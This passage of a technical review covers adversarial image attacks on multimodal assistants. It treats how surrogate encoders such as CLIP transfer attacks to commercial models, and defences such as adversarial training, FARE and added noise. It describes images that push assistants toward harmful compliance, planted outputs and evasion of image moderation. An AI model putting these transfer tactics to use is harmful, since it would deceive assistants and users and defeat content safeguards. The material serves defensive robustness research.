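A missing error rate is a bigger problem in a medical test from the same study. Zhang and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays, and GPT-4.1 put 61% of them in the wrong one of four diagnostic categories, which the researchers present as evidence of an alarming weakness. We can't tell how many of these errors the attack caused without knowing how often GPT-4.1 misread the original X-rays. That rate could be high, since random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time and the researchers note that two of the categories are hard to tell apart.

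### How the success criterion moves the figures

Wang and colleagues use the same test as Nie and colleagues, counting a success when the victim's descriptions of the altered picture and the target score above 0.5 for similarity. According to the scoring instructions, a score of 0.5 to 0.7 means that the two descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. Wang and colleagues also calculated success rates for stricter thresholds:

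| Score needed | M-Attack on GPT-4o | M-Attack on GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack on GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 68.1% | 23.0% | 92.5% | 60.8% |
| Above 0.6 | 47.8% | 9.8% | 81.4% | 40.8% |
| Above 0.7 | 38.3% | 6.5% | 73.7% | 31.8% |
| Above 0.8 | 22.4% | 2.1% | 54.3% | 17.7% |
| Above 0.9 | 6.4% | 0.2% | 20.6% | 3.0% |

More than half of M-Attack's successes on GPT-5.4 no longer count when the success threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and at 0.8 the attack almost never succeeds.

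Nie and colleagues report 29.1% for M-Attack on GPT-5.4 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 2.1% in this table. Most of the gap comes from the threshold. At 0.5, the 2.1% becomes 23.0%, which leaves about six points for other differences between the studies.

Two studies tested M-Attack, FOA-Attack, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack on models they call GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They used the same budget, the same number of pictures from the same collections, and the same scoring instructions, but Nie and colleagues report success rates 5 to 23 points higher than the other study in ten of the twelve attack-model pairs. The largest gap is for M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 3.1, where they report 66.7% and the other study reports 43.8%. The studies may have drawn different target pictures, used different judge models, or tested different versions of Gemini. A gap of 10 or 20 points between two assistants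 in different studies is therefore weak evidence about their encoders.

A stricter threshold can also make a victim look less like the surrogates. At a threshold of 0.5, M-Attack succeeds 2.9 times as often on LLaVA-1.6, whose encoder comes from CLIP, as on GPT-5.4. At 0.8, it succeeds 15 times as often, though neither encoder has changed. LLaVA-1.6's brief answers may add to the effect.

Chance matches hardly affect these figures. COA, an older attack that uses only one small CLIP encoder, never reached 0.5 on any of the six commercial models that Wang and colleagues tested. Evidently, descriptions of unrelated pictures almost never pass the threshold, so *C*, the rate without an effective attack, is close to zero.

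### What the choice of surrogates reveals

If a product used one of the surrogate encoders unchanged and prepared images the same way, that encoder alone should be an excellent surrogate. Adding others would help little and might weaken the attack, since part of the perturbation would go towards fooling encoders the product doesn't have. If no surrogate matches the product's encoder, a group of surrogates should work better than any one of them. Researchers can check this by removing surrogates one at a time.

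Dong and colleagues attacked Bard with 20 pictures, using three encoders separately and in combination. Attacks using one encoder fooled Bard on at most one picture, those using two fooled it on two or three, and the attack using all three fooled it on four. These numbers are very small, but the totals show a clearer pattern, with one success in 60 attempts for single encoders and seven in 60 for pairs.

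Attacks built on single encoders almost all failed, so Bard probably didn't use any of the three encoders unchanged with matching image preparation. One success in 20 pictures is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 25%, but we would expect a much higher rate if Bard had contained that encoder. When Cui and colleagues attacked LLaVA's own encoder with half this budget, LLaVA's accuracy at naming main objects fell by almost half. Bard could still have used a further-trained version of one of the three, or compressed the pictures in a way that weakened the attack.

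Nie and colleagues made a similar comparison with O-Attack on their six assistants:

| CLIP surrogates | Average success |
|---|---|
| One | 60.0% |
| Two | 70.3% or 74.9%, depending on the pair |
| Three | 81.4% |
| Four | 82.2% |

The steady rise suggests that the surrogates capture different parts of a general weakness and that no single one matches the victims, but an average could hide an exception among the six. The set also omits OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP in LLaVA, so the test can't show whether a product uses the CLIP encoder that open assistants most often reused. Zhang and colleagues included ViT-L/14 in their attacks on commercial models, but only alongside two smaller CLIP encoders.

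Some attackers add encoders from outside the CLIP family. When Wang and colleagues added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to M-Attack's three CLIP surrogates, average success on six open assistants rose from 56% to 68%. Success rose most, by 23 points, on InternVL3-78B, a much larger model from the same series as InternVL3-1B. It rose by 8 to 11 points on the other five.

An outsider might be able to detect family relationships this way, by adding a candidate encoder to the group and checking whether success on a commercial assistant jumps, but a related surrogate doesn't always produce a visible jump. In the same experiment, success on InternVL3.5-14B, from the next generation of the InternVL project, rose by 7.5 points, the smallest gain of all, though it started from a higher level and had less room to improve. The researchers added both surrogates together, so we can't tell how much of any gain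 came from DINOv2.

This comparison covered only open assistants. On commercial ones, the evidence is mixed on whether other types of encoder help. MPCAttack includes the same two extra surrogates, while M-Attack-V2 uses only CLIP encoders. On GPT-5.4, M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by three points in one study and trailed it by one point in the other. On Gemini 3.1, MPCAttack was ahead in both studies, by 11 and 19 points. The two attacks also differ in method, so the extra surrogates may not explain these differences. O-Attack did better than both on GPT-5.4 with only three CLIP encoders.

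### Why success with CLIP doesn't show that a product contains CLIP

It is tempting to reason that if images computed on CLIP mislead a product, the product must contain CLIP. The strength of this inference depends on how often the same attack works on assistants that don't contain it. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{CLIP} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{not CLIP} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{CLIP})}{P(\text{not CLIP})} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{CLIP})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{not CLIP})}$$

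How much we learn about a product's encoder from a successful attack depends on the ratio of the attack's success rates against the two kinds of encoder. O-Attack succeeded on 95.5% of pictures with LLaVA-1.6, which uses a CLIP encoder, and on 88.3% with Qwen3-VL, whose encoder comes from SigLIP 2, so the ratio is about 1.08. Someone who initially thought a product equally likely to use either kind would raise the probability of CLIP from 50% to only 52% after one successful picture.

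Testing a thousand pictures doesn't solve the problem, because resolution, the language model and the style of the answers affect all the results in the same direction, so the results aren't independent evidence. The overall success rates aren't evidence of a CLIP encoder either. O-Attack succeeded between 77% and 82% of the time on GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, which is between its rates on Gemma 3 (71.4%) and Qwen3-VL, neither of which has a CLIP encoder.

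An attack's success rate can be a badly misleading measure of how closely a commercial assistant's encoder resembles CLIP. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GDA succeeded on 80.0% of pictures with GPT-4o and 55.4% with LLaVA-1.5, even though LLaVA-1.5 is built on CLIP. GPT-4o's rate was probably higher because the commercial models faced a stronger attack, which used three surrogates instead of one and randomly varied the inputs.

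A failed attack is just as hard to interpret as a successful one, because the result depends on the attack method as well as the victim. M-Attack failed on 71% of pictures with GPT-5.4, but O-Attack succeeded on most pictures with the same model and the same surrogates. In a test of 100 pictures, Wang and colleagues found that PRAF-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36% when they stopped using the surrogates' intermediate layers.

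Image processing can also hide a match between encoders by weakening the attack. When Wang and colleagues compressed altered pictures as JPEG files, M-Attack's average success rate on four open assistants fell from 61% to 41%, although the assistants' encoders hadn't changed. A commercial service may compress or resize uploads without telling users. It may also run separate filters, such as the face and offensive-content detectors that Dong and colleagues found in Bard.

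An attack that transfers well is a particularly poor test for a shared encoder, because its designers have tried to make it independent of any one encoder. A better test would compute the perturbation on a single encoder, with a small budget and without the usual aids to transfer. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, images computed on the ordinary CLIP ruined LLaVA-1.5's captions but barely affected Qwen-VL's. If an attack succeeded on 90% of pictures when the encoder matched and 10% when it didn't, one success would raise the probability of a match from 50% to 90%.

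Such a test would still need calibration. The researcher would have to try attack images made using several candidate encoders on open assistants with known designs, then look for a candidate whose images work unusually well on the commercial product. A clear match would be good evidence of shared weights, especially if it persisted across different types of picture. The lack of a match would be weaker evidence against shared weights, since further training or different image preparation could have hidden the connection.

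### What outsiders can conclude

An outsider can establish that a particular version of a product was vulnerable, and estimate how often a given attack worked on it, without knowing the product's encoder. Attackers don't need to know the encoder either. Services that use such assistants to moderate images are also at risk, because altering a picture can make prohibited content look harmless to the assistant.

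Outsiders can't calculate a reuse share for the product because they can't tell whether a success rate on an unknown encoder is an *A* or a *B*. Even if the developer said its encoder was "based on" a public one, the answer would still be uncertain, because the effect of further training varies so much. Researchers would need the encoder's weights, or the developer would have to run the comparison for them.

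Nie and colleagues count Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo-V2.5 among their ten frontier commercial models, but also describe all four as open-weight. Researchers could therefore compute one set of attack images on a model's own encoder and another on CLIP, then test both on that model to measure *A* and *B* for a large, recent assistant. Nie and colleagues used only the CLIP surrogates, so their success rates of 62% to 85% on these four models don't measure how much better the attack would work with each model's own encoder.

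## What happens when the encoder is hardened

If these attacks do their damage in the encoder, making the encoder harder to disturb should protect the whole assistant, even if nothing else in it changes. Hardening the encoder therefore also tests whether the damage happens there. The results depend on which model the attacker uses to compute the images. In a white-box test, the attacker computes new images on the hardened assistant itself; in a transfer test, the attacker computes them on another model. An assistant can do very well in a transfer test and still lose most of its accuracy in a white-box test.

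### Adversarial training

The standard way to harden a network is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Each training step starts with the inner maximum, the attacker's problem, by running projected gradient descent, usually for two to ten iterations, to find a perturbation δ that makes the network's loss on image *x* as large as possible. It then turns to the outer minimum, the defender's problem, and adjusts the weights θ so that the network gives the right answer *y* for the altered image. Old perturbations stop working as the weights change, so new ones have to be computed throughout training.

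Adversarial training needs another pass through the network for every attack step. According to Wang and colleagues, this often adds five to ten times as much computation, which is why the first hardened versions of CLIP were made by briefly training the existing model further.

TeCoA, the earlier of the two hardened copies of CLIP that Mei and colleagues used, learned to match altered ImageNet pictures to their category names. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two drawbacks. The training uses no category names beyond ImageNet's, so it can distort how the encoder represents everything else. It also measures matches by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so it can freely change the lengths that assistants depend on.

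### A hardened replacement for CLIP

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE to avoid both problems. Its loss uses no labels or captions, only the original CLIP encoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)$ is the original encoder's vector for the unaltered picture, and $\phi(z)$ is the new encoder's vector for the worst altered version *z*. Training pulls $\phi(z)$ towards $\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)$. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would give every altered picture the vector that CLIP gives the unaltered one, and unaltered pictures would keep their old vectors. An assistant built on CLIP could then use the new encoder without retraining.

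Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that keeping the vectors close preserves CLIP's ability to match pictures to captions. If a vector moves by 10% of its length, its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.2. The further training took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training.

The loss applies to the summary vector, which LLaVA discards. FARE protects LLaVA anyway, presumably because the patch vectors pass through the same layers.

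The next table shows white-box results for LLaVA-1.5 at 4/255. The researchers changed only the encoder and computed new attack images through the complete assistant each time. CIDEr measures how much a caption overlaps with human-written ones, giving rare phrases more weight. The number after FARE or TeCoA is the perturbation budget used in training, in units of 1/255.

| Encoder | Captions, no attack (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked | General questions, no attack | General questions, attacked |
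|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

Changing only the encoder raised the caption score under attack from 3.1 to 40.9. The protection is partial, since the FARE-4 version still lost 60% of its normal score. On ordinary pictures, FARE-4 reduced the caption score by 11% and lowered accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 37.1% to 27.6%. The assistant also became less accurate on questions about whether an object was in a picture.

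Hardening did more against targeted attacks. The researchers tried to make LLaVA output six chosen texts, such as advice to sell stocks, testing each text on 25 pictures. All 150 attempts succeeded against ordinary CLIP, even with a perturbation limit of 2/255, while none succeeded against FARE-4 at 4/255. However, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that such attacks mostly succeed against FARE at 8/255.

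FARE also made images designed to get LLaVA to comply with harmful requests less effective. Without a perturbation, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests using CLIP and 13 using FARE-4. With a perturbation of size 32/255, it complied with 28 using CLIP and 16 using FARE-4. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that better attacks might show that FARE offers less protection than these results suggest.

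Researchers still evaluate hardened encoders by putting them into an otherwise unchanged assistant. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with LLaVA-1.5 and computes separate adversarial images against each version of the model, so it too measures white-box robustness.

### Images computed on ordinary CLIP

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested transfer. They took the images they had computed on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo with ordinary CLIP and showed each set to both assistants. The table gives caption scores at 4/255.

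| Images computed on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with FARE-4 | OpenFlamingo with CLIP | OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 102.4 | 79.7 | 74.1 |
| LLaVA with CLIP | 3.1 | 105.3 | 8.3 | 75.7 |
| OpenFlamingo with CLIP | 25.5 | 108.8 | 1.1 | 79.9 |

The two assistants use different language models and connect them to the encoder in different ways. Even so, attack images made on the other assistant removed 78% of LLaVA's score and 90% of OpenFlamingo's, compared with 97% and 99% for images made on the same assistant. The cross-assistant results provide a fairer value of *A* for calculating the reuse share, which the encoder swaps in LLaVA lacked. As values of *A*, the same-assistant (white-box) figures are too high by 19 percentage points for LLaVA and 9 for OpenFlamingo.

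With FARE-4, the same images did no measurable damage. Some scores are higher than without an attack, probably because the two sets of scores come from different numbers of pictures. At the same budget, LLaVA with FARE-4 scores at least 105 on attack images computed on ordinary CLIP, but only 40.9 in the white-box test, where the images are computed on LLaVA with FARE-4 itself.

An assistant's developer could therefore block existing adversarial images by switching to FARE, but an attacker can download FARE too. Once the attacker knows about the switch, the white-box result better indicates the remaining risk.

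### Hardening during pretraining

FARE has to keep its vectors close to CLIP's, which may limit how robust it can become. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested encoders without this constraint. The main one, AdvXLCLIP-L, was adversarially trained throughout to match images with captions from web-scale data, and it has the same size and architecture as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder. The researchers built each encoder into LLaVA by training a projector for it and then adjusting the language model.

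They attacked each finished assistant with perturbations of up to 8/255, using a sequence of increasingly compute-intensive attacks and repeating the search on images where earlier attacks had failed. The captioning columns show the average CIDEr score over two datasets, and the question columns show the average accuracy over four.

| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
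|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, hardened on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE-4 by an average of 28 CIDEr points in captioning and 11.7 percentage points in question answering. The paper reports these as gains over "plug-and-play" encoders, which can replace CLIP without retraining, but in this comparison the FARE version also went through LLaVA's training. The gain therefore seems to come from how the encoders were hardened, not from fitting the assistant around one of them.

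AdvXLCLIP-L also loses less accuracy on ordinary pictures than FARE does, dropping about 4 CIDEr points and 2.7 percentage points below CLIP. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, did even better at captioning under attack and scored slightly higher than CLIP on unaltered COCO photographs, at 122.7 against 121.3. AdvXL-G is larger than AdvXLCLIP-L but does worse, so size isn't the main reason for the robustness. After its web-scale training, AdvXL-G had a further stage of adversarial training on ImageNet, which may have narrowed what it represents.

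The strength of the attack matters when comparing these encoders, because a weak attack can make a modest defence look much better than it is. After a single 100-step attack at the same budget, the FARE version had an average caption score of 39.0, three times its score after the full attack sequence.

Wang and colleagues also trained their encoder, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start. At 4/255 it classified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 35.4% for FARE-4 and none for ordinary CLIP. On unaltered pictures its accuracy was 74.8%, close to CLIP's 76.6%. ΔCLIP is a larger network trained on different data, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference from FARE.

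All these results are white-box. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* adds a small transfer test on 100 pictures, in which the attacker computed adversarial images on five public encoders, including SigLIP, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Both sizes of AdvXLCLIP named the main object correctly 10% to 12% more often than the best earlier hardened encoder, a gap of roughly ten pictures.

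### Hardening everything except the encoder

A hardened encoder protects the assistant, but this alone doesn't show that the weakness was in the encoder. The image reaches the language model only through the encoder, so an encoder whose output barely changes when the image is altered would also protect an oversensitive projector or language model. A more informative experiment is to leave the ordinary encoder unchanged and train the rest of the assistant to cope with altered images.

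*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers froze CLIP and adversarially trained the projector and language model, using perturbations of up to 4/255 computed through the whole assistant. Without an attack, the average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both were still close to zero under the full sequence of attacks. Wang and colleagues also ended up with what they call a "completely crashed model" when they tried adversarial training on an assistant with ordinary CLIP.

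The altered vectors probably contain too little usable information about the original picture. A language model trained on them can't learn to produce the right answer, and may learn to rely less on images in general. A different training method might work better, but two teams failed independently.

The same training helped when the encoder was already robust. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the CIDEr caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On unaltered pictures, the caption score fell by 4 points and question accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Replacing ordinary CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L had already added 40.5 CIDEr points under attack, so the encoder accounted for about 95% of the total gain in captioning. Its share of the gain in question answering was 86%.

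Training the robust encoder along with the rest of the assistant removed the benefit. The caption score under attack fell to 35.1, below the 41.6 of the assistant with no adversarial training outside its encoder. The assistant's own training is far smaller than the encoder's web-scale pretraining and apparently damaged what the encoder had learned in pretraining.

These experiments locate the weakness in the encoder. They don't show whether an attack works because the victim reuses the encoder it was built on or because it exploits a weakness common to many encoders, since both kinds of attack have to pass through the victim's encoder.

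### Assistants with two encoders

Some assistants combine two encoders, which raises the possibility of keeping CLIP for accuracy and adding a robust encoder for safety. The same study tested this at 4/255 with a simpler attack:

| Encoders in LLaVA | COCO captions, no attack | COCO captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 |
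| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 |

An assistant that combines a hardened encoder with CLIP is as accurate on ordinary pictures as one that uses CLIP alone, and almost as vulnerable to attack. The researchers conclude that an assistant is only as robust as its weakest encoder. The language model probably learned to rely on CLIP's vectors during training because they were more informative, and so was misled when the attack altered them. An attacker who has only the public encoder might therefore still succeed against an assistant with a second, private one. However, the attack images in this test were computed through the whole assistant, so the test doesn't measure how well such an attack would work.

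### Adding noise to the picture

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so the same researchers also tried a defence that needs little and leaves the weights unchanged. They added random noise to each picture before LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder received it. The noise barely affected answers about pictures that had not been attacked, but it raised performance under attack from nearly zero to about the level of assistants with robust encoders.

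Random noise disrupts adversarial perturbations because they are precisely tuned. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between the projector's outputs for altered and unaltered pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71, so the noise undid part of the damage before the language model received those outputs. Changes to the prompt, such as a warning that the image might be altered, helped only slightly.

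The paper calls this a black-box setting, but the attacker has the assistant's architecture, weights and gradients. What the attacker lacks is knowledge of the processing that the user applies to the picture. In a harder version of the test, the attacker knew the range of the noise but not the particular noise that LLaVA would receive, and looked for a perturbation that worked on average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\mathcal{L}(x + \delta + \eta)\big]$$

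where η is the random noise. The defence still helped considerably. However, the researchers say that the improvement doesn't extend to fully adaptive attackers, who know everything about the defence and design the attack around it. A service that relied on noise would have to keep at least some details secret.

This experiment used images made with the victim model itself, so it doesn't show how noise affects transferred images. Noise might stop fewer transferred images, because attacks such as O-Attack already vary the picture at random during the computation and so depend less on precise tuning.

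### Hardened encoders as tools for attackers

Publishing a robust encoder helps developers defend their models, but it also gives attackers a new surrogate on which to compute adversarial images. When Mei and colleagues ran VEAttack on hardened copies of CLIP, the resulting images did far more damage to several other assistants than images computed on ordinary CLIP.

They found the same effect in models that match pictures with captions. In the next table, the attacker alters the pictures and succeeds when the correct match no longer ranks first. ALBEF is an image-text model from a different developer, and CLIP-CNN is a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder. DRA is an attack designed to transfer between models of this kind.

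| Attack and surrogate | ALBEF, finding the caption | ALBEF, finding the picture | CLIP-CNN, finding the caption | CLIP-CNN, finding the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEAttack on CLIP | 16.6% | 32.2% | 44.1% | 53.6% |
| VEAttack on FARE | 35.4% | 48.8% | 55.2% | 63.1% |
| DRA on CLIP | 27.8% | 42.8% | 64.9% | 69.5% |

Replacing CLIP with FARE as the surrogate, without changing the attack method, more than doubled success in the first column. This simple attack then outperformed DRA on ALBEF, though not on CLIP-CNN. Neither victim model shares weights with the surrogate, so the improvement is in how well the attack transfers to other models in general.

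Mei and colleagues attribute it to the larger changes in meaning an attacker must make to fool a robust encoder. Wang and colleagues found support for this when they ran ordinary attacks on an assistant whose encoder and language model had both been adversarially trained. The perturbations sometimes turned into writing in the picture. Many separately trained encoders can recognize writing, whereas the fragile patterns that fool ordinary CLIP may not affect them.

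A hardened surrogate can even produce a negative reuse share, meaning that the attack does more damage to a model with an unrelated encoder than to one with the surrogate's own. Adversarial images made with FARE removed 53% of the caption score from LLaVA with FARE and 91% from MiniGPT-4, whose encoder was trained separately, for a share of about −72%. However, the attack on MiniGPT-4 had twice the budget, and MiniGPT-4's encoder isn't hardened.

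The added risk depends on which encoder an assistant uses. Keeping FARE private does little to protect assistants that contain ordinary CLIP, because attackers can already use CLIP itself, which is a better surrogate. The added risk is greatest for assistants with other ordinary encoders, because attack images made with CLIP often fail to mislead them. Assistants that use a separately developed robust encoder may be fairly safe, since images made with FARE hardly affected the AdvXL versions in Malik and colleagues' transfer test.

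Mei and colleagues call for encoders that resist attacks without being good surrogates, and say that defending against images computed on robust encoders is an unsolved problem. AdvXL may be closer to this than FARE is, since images computed on it did little damage to the ordinary CLIP version. Testing those images on assistants that use EVA-CLIP or SigLIP would show whether AdvXL is a poor surrogate in general or only for CLIP.
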